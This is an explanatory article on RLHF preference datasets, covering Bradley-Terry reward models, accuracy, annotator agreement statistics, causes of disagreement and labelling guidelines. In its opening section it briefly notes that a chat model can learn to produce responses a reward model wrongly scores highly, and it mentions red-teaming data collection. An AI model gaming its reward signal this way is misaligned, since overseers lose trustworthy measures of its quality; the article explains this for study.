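# Annotator guidelines, annotator disagreement and the accuracy of reward models across preference datasets

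## What are preference data, and what does a reward model's accuracy on them measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when quality is easier to recognise than to define. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick one. RLHF became widely known when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and it is still one stage of the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. Standard RLHF uses a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher when people would like the response better.

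Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of human choices it reproduces on comparisons it was not trained on. People disagree about many of these comparisons, and different teams have given annotators different instructions. Both affect what an accuracy of, say, 75% means.

### One pair, from prompt to chat model

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice is safe to eat after a night on the kitchen counter. A language model produces two responses. Response A says in one sentence that it isn't and should be thrown away. Response B gives the same advice in four paragraphs, with the name of the bacterium, cooling times and a note on reheating. An annotator, usually a person but sometimes another language model, reads both and labels A as better. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair, and a preference dataset is a collection of such pairs.

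The label records only which of the two responses did better in the comparison. Both may be right or both wrong, and Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need not be correct.

Developers then train the reward model on the dataset. They typically start from a language model that can already answer questions and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single score. Training adjusts the model until responses labelled better tend to score higher than those labelled worse. In the last stage, the chat model writes several responses to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the chat model towards responses that score well. No annotator needs to check these scores, so the chat model can learn to produce responses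 that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The step from labels to scores rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength of a response is written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the probability becomes

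$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred to B. The prediction depends only on this difference, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own, and adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

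Training minimises the average, over all pairs in the dataset, of the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}).$$

With the scores above, the rice pair contributes a loss of 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. If the choice was B, training would narrow the gap between the scores and eventually raise B's score above A's.

Bradley and Terry's model allows for inconsistent labels because it treats each choice as a noisy reflection of the underlying strengths. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the loss over their labels is lowest at a score difference of about 0.85, which the sigmoid converts to a 70% probability of preferring A. The model does not represent the reason for the split. A 70–30 split produces the same score difference whether 70 people want short answers and 30 want thorough ones, or all 100 find the choice hard. *From Approximation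 to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls a single score "especially crude" for tasks with several valid trade-offs, and gives concision against completeness as an example.

### Accuracy on five pairs

Accuracy discards the probabilities and keeps only the ranking. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it over a set of $N$ preference pairs, where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the labelled winner and $y^-$ the labelled loser, as

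$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}\!\left[r(x_i,y_i^+)>r(x_i,y_i^-)\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[r(x_i,y_i^+)=r(x_i,y_i^-)\right]\right).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. A reward model therefore gets one point when it scores the labelled winner higher, half a point when it scores the two responses equally, and zero when it scores the loser higher. Five invented pairs show the arithmetic.

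| Pair | Score of labelled winner | Score of labelled loser | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ½ |
| 5 | −1.2 | −3.0 | 1 |

The credits add up to 3.5, so the accuracy is 70%. If ties earned nothing, it would be 60%. With half credit for ties, a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the same as random guessing would get on average. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so pair 2, where the scores differ by only a tenth of a point, counts as much as pair 1.

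The formula works for anything that assigns a number to a response. Razin and colleagues apply it to explicit reward models, which have the added scoring layer, and to implicit ones, which score a response by comparing its probability under a language model with its probability under a reference model.

The five pairs could be held out from the dataset used for training, or they could come from another dataset. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates these two tests. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the source dataset shows whether the model has learned that dataset's preferences. Accuracy on a target dataset shows whether what it learned is still useful with other prompts and other styles of response. According to the paper, each dataset also has its own annotation protocol, so the standard of correctness may change along with the prompts and responses.

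### Three steps in the making of a dataset

To see where that standard enters, it helps to split the making of a dataset into stages. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of drawing a particular prompt $p$, pair of responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and label $y$ as a product of three terms:

$$\Pr(p)\;\cdot\;\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\;\cdot\;\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p).$$

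Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ stand for the texts of the responses, not their scores. The prompt often comes from a person. One or more language models then generate candidate responses to it, and an annotator supplies the label based on the prompt and the responses.

The second step limits what the third can reveal. If both answers to the rice question had been one sentence long, no annotator could have shown a preference for brevity. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the label.

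### What a guideline fixes

The third step depends on who the annotators are and on their annotation guideline, the set of instructions that defines "better" and explains how to record it. Lambert describes the guidelines that developers and data vendors agree on as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. OpenAI published a well-known example for its 2022 model InstructGPT.

A guideline gives annotators the criterion for choosing between responses, which might be helpfulness, harmlessness, factual accuracy or which response they would rather receive. It may also rank several criteria, so that annotators know which to follow when they conflict. Both responses about the rice are correct and safe, but an annotator told to prefer the shortest adequate answer would choose A, and one told to prefer the most informative answer would choose B.

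How annotators record their choice also matters. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators who see no difference must still choose a side. Some projects instead rate each response separately and then build pairs, for instance by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Before training, developers commonly reduce the graded answers to just a winner and a loser. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they sometimes also calibrate labels across individual annotators, without always documenting how.

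When several people label the same pair, the dataset's makers need a rule for merging their answers. If three of five annotators prefer A, a majority vote records a plain win for A, called a hard label. A soft label keeps the proportion, 0.6. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on both kinds of label. With the soft label, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance that A wins. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes the model toward unlimited confidence in A, even though the annotators split three to two. Accuracy computed on the majority label doesn't reflect the split either.

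Written instructions do not guarantee uniform labels. Annotators who read the same guideline carefully can still judge a borderline pair differently, and Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest check on the labels is to have two annotators judge the same pairs independently and measure their raw agreement, the percentage of pairs on which they choose the same response. As an invented example, the two annotators might judge 100 pairs, each shown as a first and a second response.

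| | Annotator 2 picks first | Annotator 2 picks second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks first | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Annotator 1 picks second | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, so raw agreement is 70%. Some of that would occur by luck. Each annotator picks the first response 60% of the time, so two people choosing at random with those habits would both pick the first on 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and both pick the second on 16% (0.4 × 0.4), which makes 52% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the annotators cover:

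$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.38,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything worse.

The same raw agreement can give very different kappas. Suppose both annotators pick the first response 80% of the time and again agree on 70 of 100 pairs, both choosing the first response in 65 and the second in 5. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement, so kappa drops to 0.06. If each annotator instead picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the raw percentage and how often each annotator picks the first response. Labels such as "fair" or "substantial" for particular ranges are conventions. Some variants of the statistic cover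 more than two annotators, and others count a slight disagreement on a graded scale as less serious than a reversal.

Both kinds of agreement are measured among annotators working on the same task. Two teams could each reach a kappa of 0.9 internally and still label the rice pair in opposite ways if one team's guideline calls for brevity and the other's for detail.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

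A target dataset can differ from its source in two ways, which machine-learning theory calls covariate shift and concept shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed standard definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding that researchers used the existing terms inconsistently. Let $x$ be the input, here the prompt with both responses, and $y$ the label. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the rule $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ stays the same. In the terms of Movva and colleagues, covariate shift changes the prompts or responses, which are the first two steps of the process, and concept shift changes the third step.

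Covariate shift would occur, for example, between a source dataset of cooking questions and a target dataset of tax questions if both were labelled under the rule that the shorter of two correct answers wins. A pair would receive the same label in either dataset, but a reward model trained on the cooking questions may still do badly on the tax questions if it cannot tell which answers about tax are correct. A more capable model could do better. RLHF itself also causes covariate shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that training moves the chat model towards new kinds of response, and the reward model may extrapolate wrongly where few similar responses have been labelled.

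Concept shift can occur even when the text is the same. Suppose two datasets contain the same rice pair, but one labels it for brevity and the other for completeness. A reward model that has learned the brevity rule perfectly will get the second label wrong, and improving on that rule will not help. Movva and colleagues found a real conflict of this kind over whether a chatbot should refuse unethical requests.

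The same notation can also represent ordinary disagreement, which is not a shift. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, treat the label at each input as a random draw, so one input can receive different labels under a single rule. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators choose A under the brevity guideline and 30 of 100 choose it under the completeness guideline. The 80–20 split is disagreement within the brevity guideline, while the fall from 80% to 30% between the two guidelines is concept shift.

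Two public preference datasets typically differ in prompts, responses and guidelines at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which the input distribution and the labelling rule both change, calling them rare and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Part of the difficulty, according to Chen and Xia, is that the usual measure of concept shift compares the two labelling rules at the same input, and the source dataset's rule is undefined at inputs the dataset doesn't contain. They instead compare each source input mainly with nearby target inputs. Preference data allow a more direct check, because annotators can relabel the same pairs under the other guideline.

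### Agreement with one set of labels

Such a relabelling can change a reward model's accuracy without any change in the model. The model's accuracy on the five pairs in the table was 70%. If a second team labelled the pairs under its own guideline and reversed the winners of pairs 1 and 5, every score in the table would stay the same, but the credits would become 0, 1, 0, ½ and 0, and accuracy would fall to 30%. If the team reversed only pair 3, accuracy would be 90%.

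Pair 3 was the model's one outright error under the original labels. The model may have misjudged the responses, or it may have learned from a source dataset whose guideline favours the other response. Annotators may also be almost evenly divided on the pair, so that the label reflects a narrow majority or the one person who happened to see it. The model loses a full point in each case, because accuracy measures agreement with one set of labels, and those labels depend on who made them and what rule they followed.

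## How often do annotators agree on the better response, and why do they disagree?

Two people who independently judge the same pair of AI responses usually prefer the same one, but disagreement is common. Raw agreement in the studies below ranges from 63% to 81%.

The oldest figures on annotator agreement come from the projects that brought RLHF to language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had annotators compare summaries of Reddit posts. For OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, both from 2022, annotators compared responses to requests made to a general assistant. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots.

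*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated kappas for two newer public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, from their individual labels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained in-house annotators with people hired from the general public. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students judged 300 pairs from a Chinese dataset written by language models.

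| Data | Who judged | Scale | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Hired annotators with each other | Graded, reduced to a side | Raw | 72% |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Researchers with each other | Graded, reduced to a side | Raw | 73% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Annotators of the training data | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Raw | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Separately hired annotators | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Raw | 77.3% |
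| Anthropic helpful-harmless (2022) | Researchers against crowdworkers | Graded choice between two | Raw | about 63% |
| MT-Bench, first turn (2023) | 58 people, mostly graduate students | A, B or tie | Raw, with ties | 63% |
| MT-Bench, first turn (2023) | The same people | A, B or tie | Raw, without ties | 81% |
| MultiPref (2024) | Four annotators per pair | Significantly or slightly better, or tie | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
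| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Three to five annotators per pair | Difference between two ratings from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| 209 in-house pairs (2024) | Expert group against external group | Better, same or worse | Raw, with ties | 70% |
| TaP (2025) | Three PhD students | A, B or tie | Raw | 76.7% to 80.0% |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The two MT-Bench figures come from the same annotators judging the same answers. Part of the gap between them arises because two annotators who guess agree 33% of the time with three options and 50% of the time with two. Leaving out ties also cuts the data from 721 comparisons to 479, mostly by removing those where one annotator picked a winner and the other called a tie. Estimates from the rounded percentages are that both annotators picked the same winner in about 390 comparisons, picked opposite winners in about 90, and called a tie in about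 65, while only one called a tie in about 175. The annotators therefore picked opposite winners in about 13% of all comparisons, much less often than a reader might infer from 63% agreement.

Studies also differ in what they mean by "without ties". When Yan and colleagues looked only at pairs judged better or worse, agreement rose from 70% to 77%, with opposite judgements on 6.5%. The researchers may have dropped the pairs that one group had called equal but kept those that only the other group had, which would explain the remaining 16.5%. Under MT-Bench's rule, which keeps a comparison only if both sides name a winner, agreement in the same data would be about 92%.

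Agreement is lower when annotators choose from more options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF project, annotators picked the best of four texts and matched the researchers' choice 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. Random guessing would match 25% of the time.

The kappas in the table correct for chance, but they also weight disagreements by size. Quadratic weighted kappa is

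$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of pairs that one annotator puts in category $i$ and the other in category $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $k$ is the number of categories. On a five-option scale such as MultiPref's, a disagreement of one step costs 1/16. Two slight preferences for opposite responses cost 1/4, and two strong ones cost 1. No raw percentage can be recovered from the result. HelpSteer2's higher kappa doesn't show that its annotators shared more preferences either, since they rated each response separately and saw different prompts and responses.

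Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. A project could therefore raise its agreement rate by collecting easier pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns against this because comparisons chosen for high agreement may teach a model only superficial lessons. The same paper also notes that the annotation interface can affect agreement.

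HelpSteer2's original release leaves out samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back for their analysis. Kappa would probably be higher on the filtered release, even though the annotators are the same.

### People who judge the same pair twice

Annotators sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments as well as with each other. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had 87 participants compare pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

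Participants who had called a response "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". The samples are small, with rough 95% intervals of 60% to 84% for strong preferences and 41% to 74% for slight ones, so it is plausible but not established that strong preferences are more stable. Participants who switched to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so not every inconsistency was a reversal. Even so, the result led the researchers to test their reward models only on the "much better" pairs.

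Raw agreement of around 70% does not prove that annotators want different things, because errors alone can produce it. Suppose an annotator has a fixed preference on every pair but records the wrong side 20% of the time. Two of their answers to the same pair match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time. To find out whether preferences differ, a project needs to measure how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs. The memory study cannot provide both measurements, because each participant judged only their own queries.

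### The case for error

Some labels are hard to defend. In one pair from Anthropic's dataset, the user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The response labelled better suggests board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) searched for such labels systematically in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* They scored the dataset with eight of the top reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark, and counted how many gave the labelled winner the higher score. All eight did on 37.1% of pairs, one to three did on 18.7%, and none did on 7.1%. The last two groups make up just over a quarter of the dataset.

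They then sampled 40 pairs from each of four levels of support, from no models to all eight, and asked three people to judge them again. These annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained their choices in writing. Where all eight models had contradicted the original label, the new annotators usually did too. Yeh and colleagues used the written explanations to sort the causes of trouble into six kinds. The table gives each kind's share in three groups: labels that all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected, pairs that most new annotators called "both bad", and pairs on which the new annotators split.

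| Cause | Label rejected by models and people | Both responses bad | New annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective query | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Plain mistakes are the most common explanation when no model's choice matches the label. But these pairs make up only 7.1% of the dataset, so the mistakes found among them amount to less than 5% of all pairs, though there may be others among the pairs on which the models were divided. Mislabelling accounts for just 2% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed. Annotators who were paying attention and writing down their reasons still disagreed, mostly because they weighed criteria differently or applied stricter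 or looser standards. The study is therefore good evidence that the dataset contains mistakes, and fairly good evidence that mistakes are not the main reason careful annotators disagree.

Yeh and colleagues' estimate of the overall problem also depends on which reward models check the labels. A reward model that disagrees with a label may have learned a different rule from its own training data. Using eight models is more reliable than using one, but they can share training data and biases. Models also tend to agree with each other. The six language models that Jin and colleagues used as annotators agreed with each other on about 90% to 96% of pairs, well above the figures for their three human annotators. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not match true human preferences. Their models are also at a disadvantage on harmlessness pairs, because they cannot indicate that both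 responses are bad.

Accuracy scores also depend on the test labels. Yeh and colleagues built a cleaned dataset by flipping the labels that no model supported and removing harmlessness pairs with low support. A model trained on the original data reached 72% accuracy on the original test set, and a model trained on the cleaned data reached 83% on that dataset's test set. If the cleaning also covered the test pairs, some of this gain comes from changed test labels and the removal of hard test pairs.

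Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, go furthest in attributing disagreement to error. They assume that each response has one true value and that any label that departs from this value is wrong. Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, flagged 39.0% of the samples in Anthropic's dataset and 3.6% of those in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series. These figures are hard to accept as error rates, because Pan and colleagues score each response by itself, whereas Anthropic's annotators only chose the better of two. A good response that lost to an excellent one can therefore look mislabelled. The method also can't account for two people who reasonably want different things, since it assumes one true value.

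The strongest support for error as a cause of disagreement comes from studies in which people reconsidered their choices. The researchers behind the 2020 summarisation project reached about 95% agreement after they discussed a comparison. In the MT-Bench study, people whose choice differed from GPT-4's saw the model's judgement. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. In both studies, people may have recognised something they had overlooked, or they may have deferred to a colleague or a confident explanation. Neither study separates these two possibilities.

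In the summarisation project, leaving out annotators with poor agreement brought no benefit, and keeping low-confidence labels was better than dropping them. This suggests that most disagreement was not error, since if it were, removing the least reliable labels should have helped.

### The case for real differences

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects differences in what annotators want. They looked for pairs with diverging preferences, where annotators favour opposite responses and at least one annotator's preference is more than slight. HelpSteer2 has ratings but no direct comparisons, so they treated a one-point difference in ratings as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a significant one.

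By this rule, 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000 are diverging. The percentages depend partly on how many people judge each pair, because each extra annotator adds another chance of dissent. If each annotator independently had a 90% chance of choosing the same side, three annotators would split on 27% of pairs and four on 34%, even if every dissent were a mistake. Requiring at least one significant preference excludes the mildest of these splits, but random error could still produce many of the rest.

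Slips are a less convincing explanation when some annotators significantly prefer one response and others significantly prefer the other. This happens in 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's. The ranking of the two datasets is reversed here, so which one looks more divided depends on how strong a disagreement must be to count.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

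| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
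| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common reason for disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. In another example, the user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes what such a server does, while the other acts as the server and shows a command prompt. The user might have wanted either. "Errors" means mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or forgive to different degrees.

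The examples are convincing, but the frequencies need some caution because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. When two responses differ in length, annotators may have disagreed about them for some other reason. The researchers also coded only diverging pairs, so they could not tell whether large differences in length are any rarer where everyone agreed. Three coders independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset. When the full set of causes had to match, their agreement was moderate but clearly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

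Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Beyond the Binary* that people can disagree because a prompt has more than one acceptable answer, such as "fall" and "summer" for the best season of the year. For 106 of 150 pairs sampled from six datasets, a majority of the three annotators judged that the prompt had more than one correct answer. They also found 26 pairs in which the responses were paraphrases of each other, like "fall" and "autumn", which gives an annotator very little basis for preferring one.

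### The case that there was no preference to record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels may not record a preference at all. They draw on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question again months later. These people had no opinion and had answered only because they were asked.

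Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference.
- A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with wording or context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misunderstood scale or careless reading.
- A genuine preference reflects a real value or taste and should stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

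In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The same person scored similar items at least 15 points apart in 19.9% of candidate pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which is compatible with the overall rate of 19.9% only if a minority of consistent annotators contributed a large share of the pairs.

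For a stricter test, they took 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given clearly different scores to the same prompt and response. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which someone could see as balanced or as evasive. All 44 cases were selected because the scores were inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes does not apply to PRISM as a whole. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of which content could support a real preference.

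PluriHarms compared prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. The comparison used only three pairs of prompts, and annotators may have noticed differences in meaning that the researchers considered unimportant.

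Annotators with below-median inconsistency also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that the inconsistent ratings were not just random noise around a shared view, since removing such noise should have left the average roughly unchanged.

This does not show that the filtered labels are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link may come from the limits of the scale. The filter may also have removed people with lenient views along with people who had no view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their experiments used scores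 for single items, so they provide less evidence about how often people choose between two responses without having a real preference.

An annotator can also have a stable preference but answer a different question from the one intended. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each will give the same answers if asked again, so a repeat test will make them look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or using statistical checks to find items that different groups interpret differently.

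### Telling the causes apart

Collecting repeat labels, rewording the instructions and asking annotators for their reasons each distinguish some of these causes from the others. The table shows the expected result of each test if only one cause were acting.

| Cause | Same person judges again | Criterion defined more precisely | Stated reason | Could a better guideline remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
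| Slip | Usually corrects the label | Little change | Does not fit the label | Hardly |
| Different taste | Same choice | Agreement rises if the guideline takes a side | Names a quality that others dislike | In the labels, not among users |
| No stable preference | Choice varies | Little change unless a tie is allowed | Vague or changing | Partly, with a tie option |
| Different reading of the criterion | Same choice | Agreement rises | Defines the word differently | Yes |

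Having an annotator label the same pair several more times can distinguish a mistake from a lack of preference. One repeat is not enough, because the label may change in both cases. Over many repeats, an annotator with a clear preference and a 10% error rate will choose the same response about nine times in ten, while one with no preference will choose it closer to five times in ten. However, annotators may remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

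Differences in taste and interpretation are harder to separate, because both persist when annotators judge the same pair again and both can change with the instructions. One way to separate them is to ask annotators which response is more informative and which they would rather receive. Annotators who agree on the first question but split on the second differ in taste. If they also split on the first, they may understand "informative" differently. Written reasons help, as they did for Yeh and colleagues, but people can make up a reason after choosing.

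The remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. Collecting more labels helps with slips. In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. When neither response is better, annotators need to be able to say so, and Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option. A better guideline helps most with differences in interpretation and thresholds, but it can also settle matters of taste by telling annotators which style to prefer. For example, a rule in favour of brevity would remove many of the verbosity disputes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 from the labels, although some users would still prefer long answers.

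The 2020 summarisation guideline listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but told annotators there were no "hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". The annotators also had worked examples, a shared chat room and office hours with the researchers. They agreed with each other 72% of the time.

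## How do labelling instructions change which response counts as better?

Projects after the 2020 summarisation study often ranked the criteria for their annotators, but not always in the same order. OpenAI used opposite priorities for InstructGPT's training labels and its final evaluation.

### The instructions behind the main datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes two tasks used to collect Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the red-teaming task, they tried to make the chatbot misbehave and chose the more harmful response. The response they did not choose therefore counts as better when developers train a model to be harmless. The helpfulness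 task produced about 118,000 comparisons and the red-teaming task about 44,000.

The researchers largely let crowdworkers define "helpful" and "harmful" by intuition. They did advise workers in writing not to reward invented facts, and to distrust web links because the chatbot had no internet access. Workers still often preferred responses with links that did not work, so the labels in this dataset can depart from its instructions.

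Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless when developing InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They told annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They hadn't used the second order in training because they would have had to decide when a model should refuse a request, which depends on the application.

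As an exception to the evaluation rule, annotators were to choose a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project, so even the training labels may not follow a single rule.

Nvidia changed its approach between datasets. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators rated each response separately on five qualities and marked it as safe or unsafe. They had no rule for comparing two responses, but worked examples illustrated the standard. One prompt asked whether a paragraph contained religious comments, "Yes or No". The response "No" scored 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence with the same meaning scored 3.

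*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) added direct comparisons of the same pairs. Annotators considered whether the responses followed the instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. If the responses were still tied, annotators chose the shorter one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) put overall helpfulness first and correctness second. It also varied the criteria by subject. For example, annotators judging code checked whether it had enough comments.

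UltraFeedback contains 64,000 prompts with four responses each. According to Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, GPT-4 scored each response for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Other researchers later averaged the four scores to turn the ratings into preference pairs. Averaging lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another, so a response with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 averages 4.25 and beats one with four 4s, even if the 2 is for truthfulness.

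Some preference data are collected without any guideline. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which is based on Reddit votes, the higher-scoring of two comments on the same post counts as better, provided it was not posted before the other.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate guideline for every pair in the part of their data that people helped to label. Human annotators checked these guidelines and then made the final judgement. In a sample of 500, reviewers rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. The models saw both responses when they wrote each guideline. If they also knew which response the original dataset had marked as better, they could have written guidelines that justified the old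 label instead of testing it.

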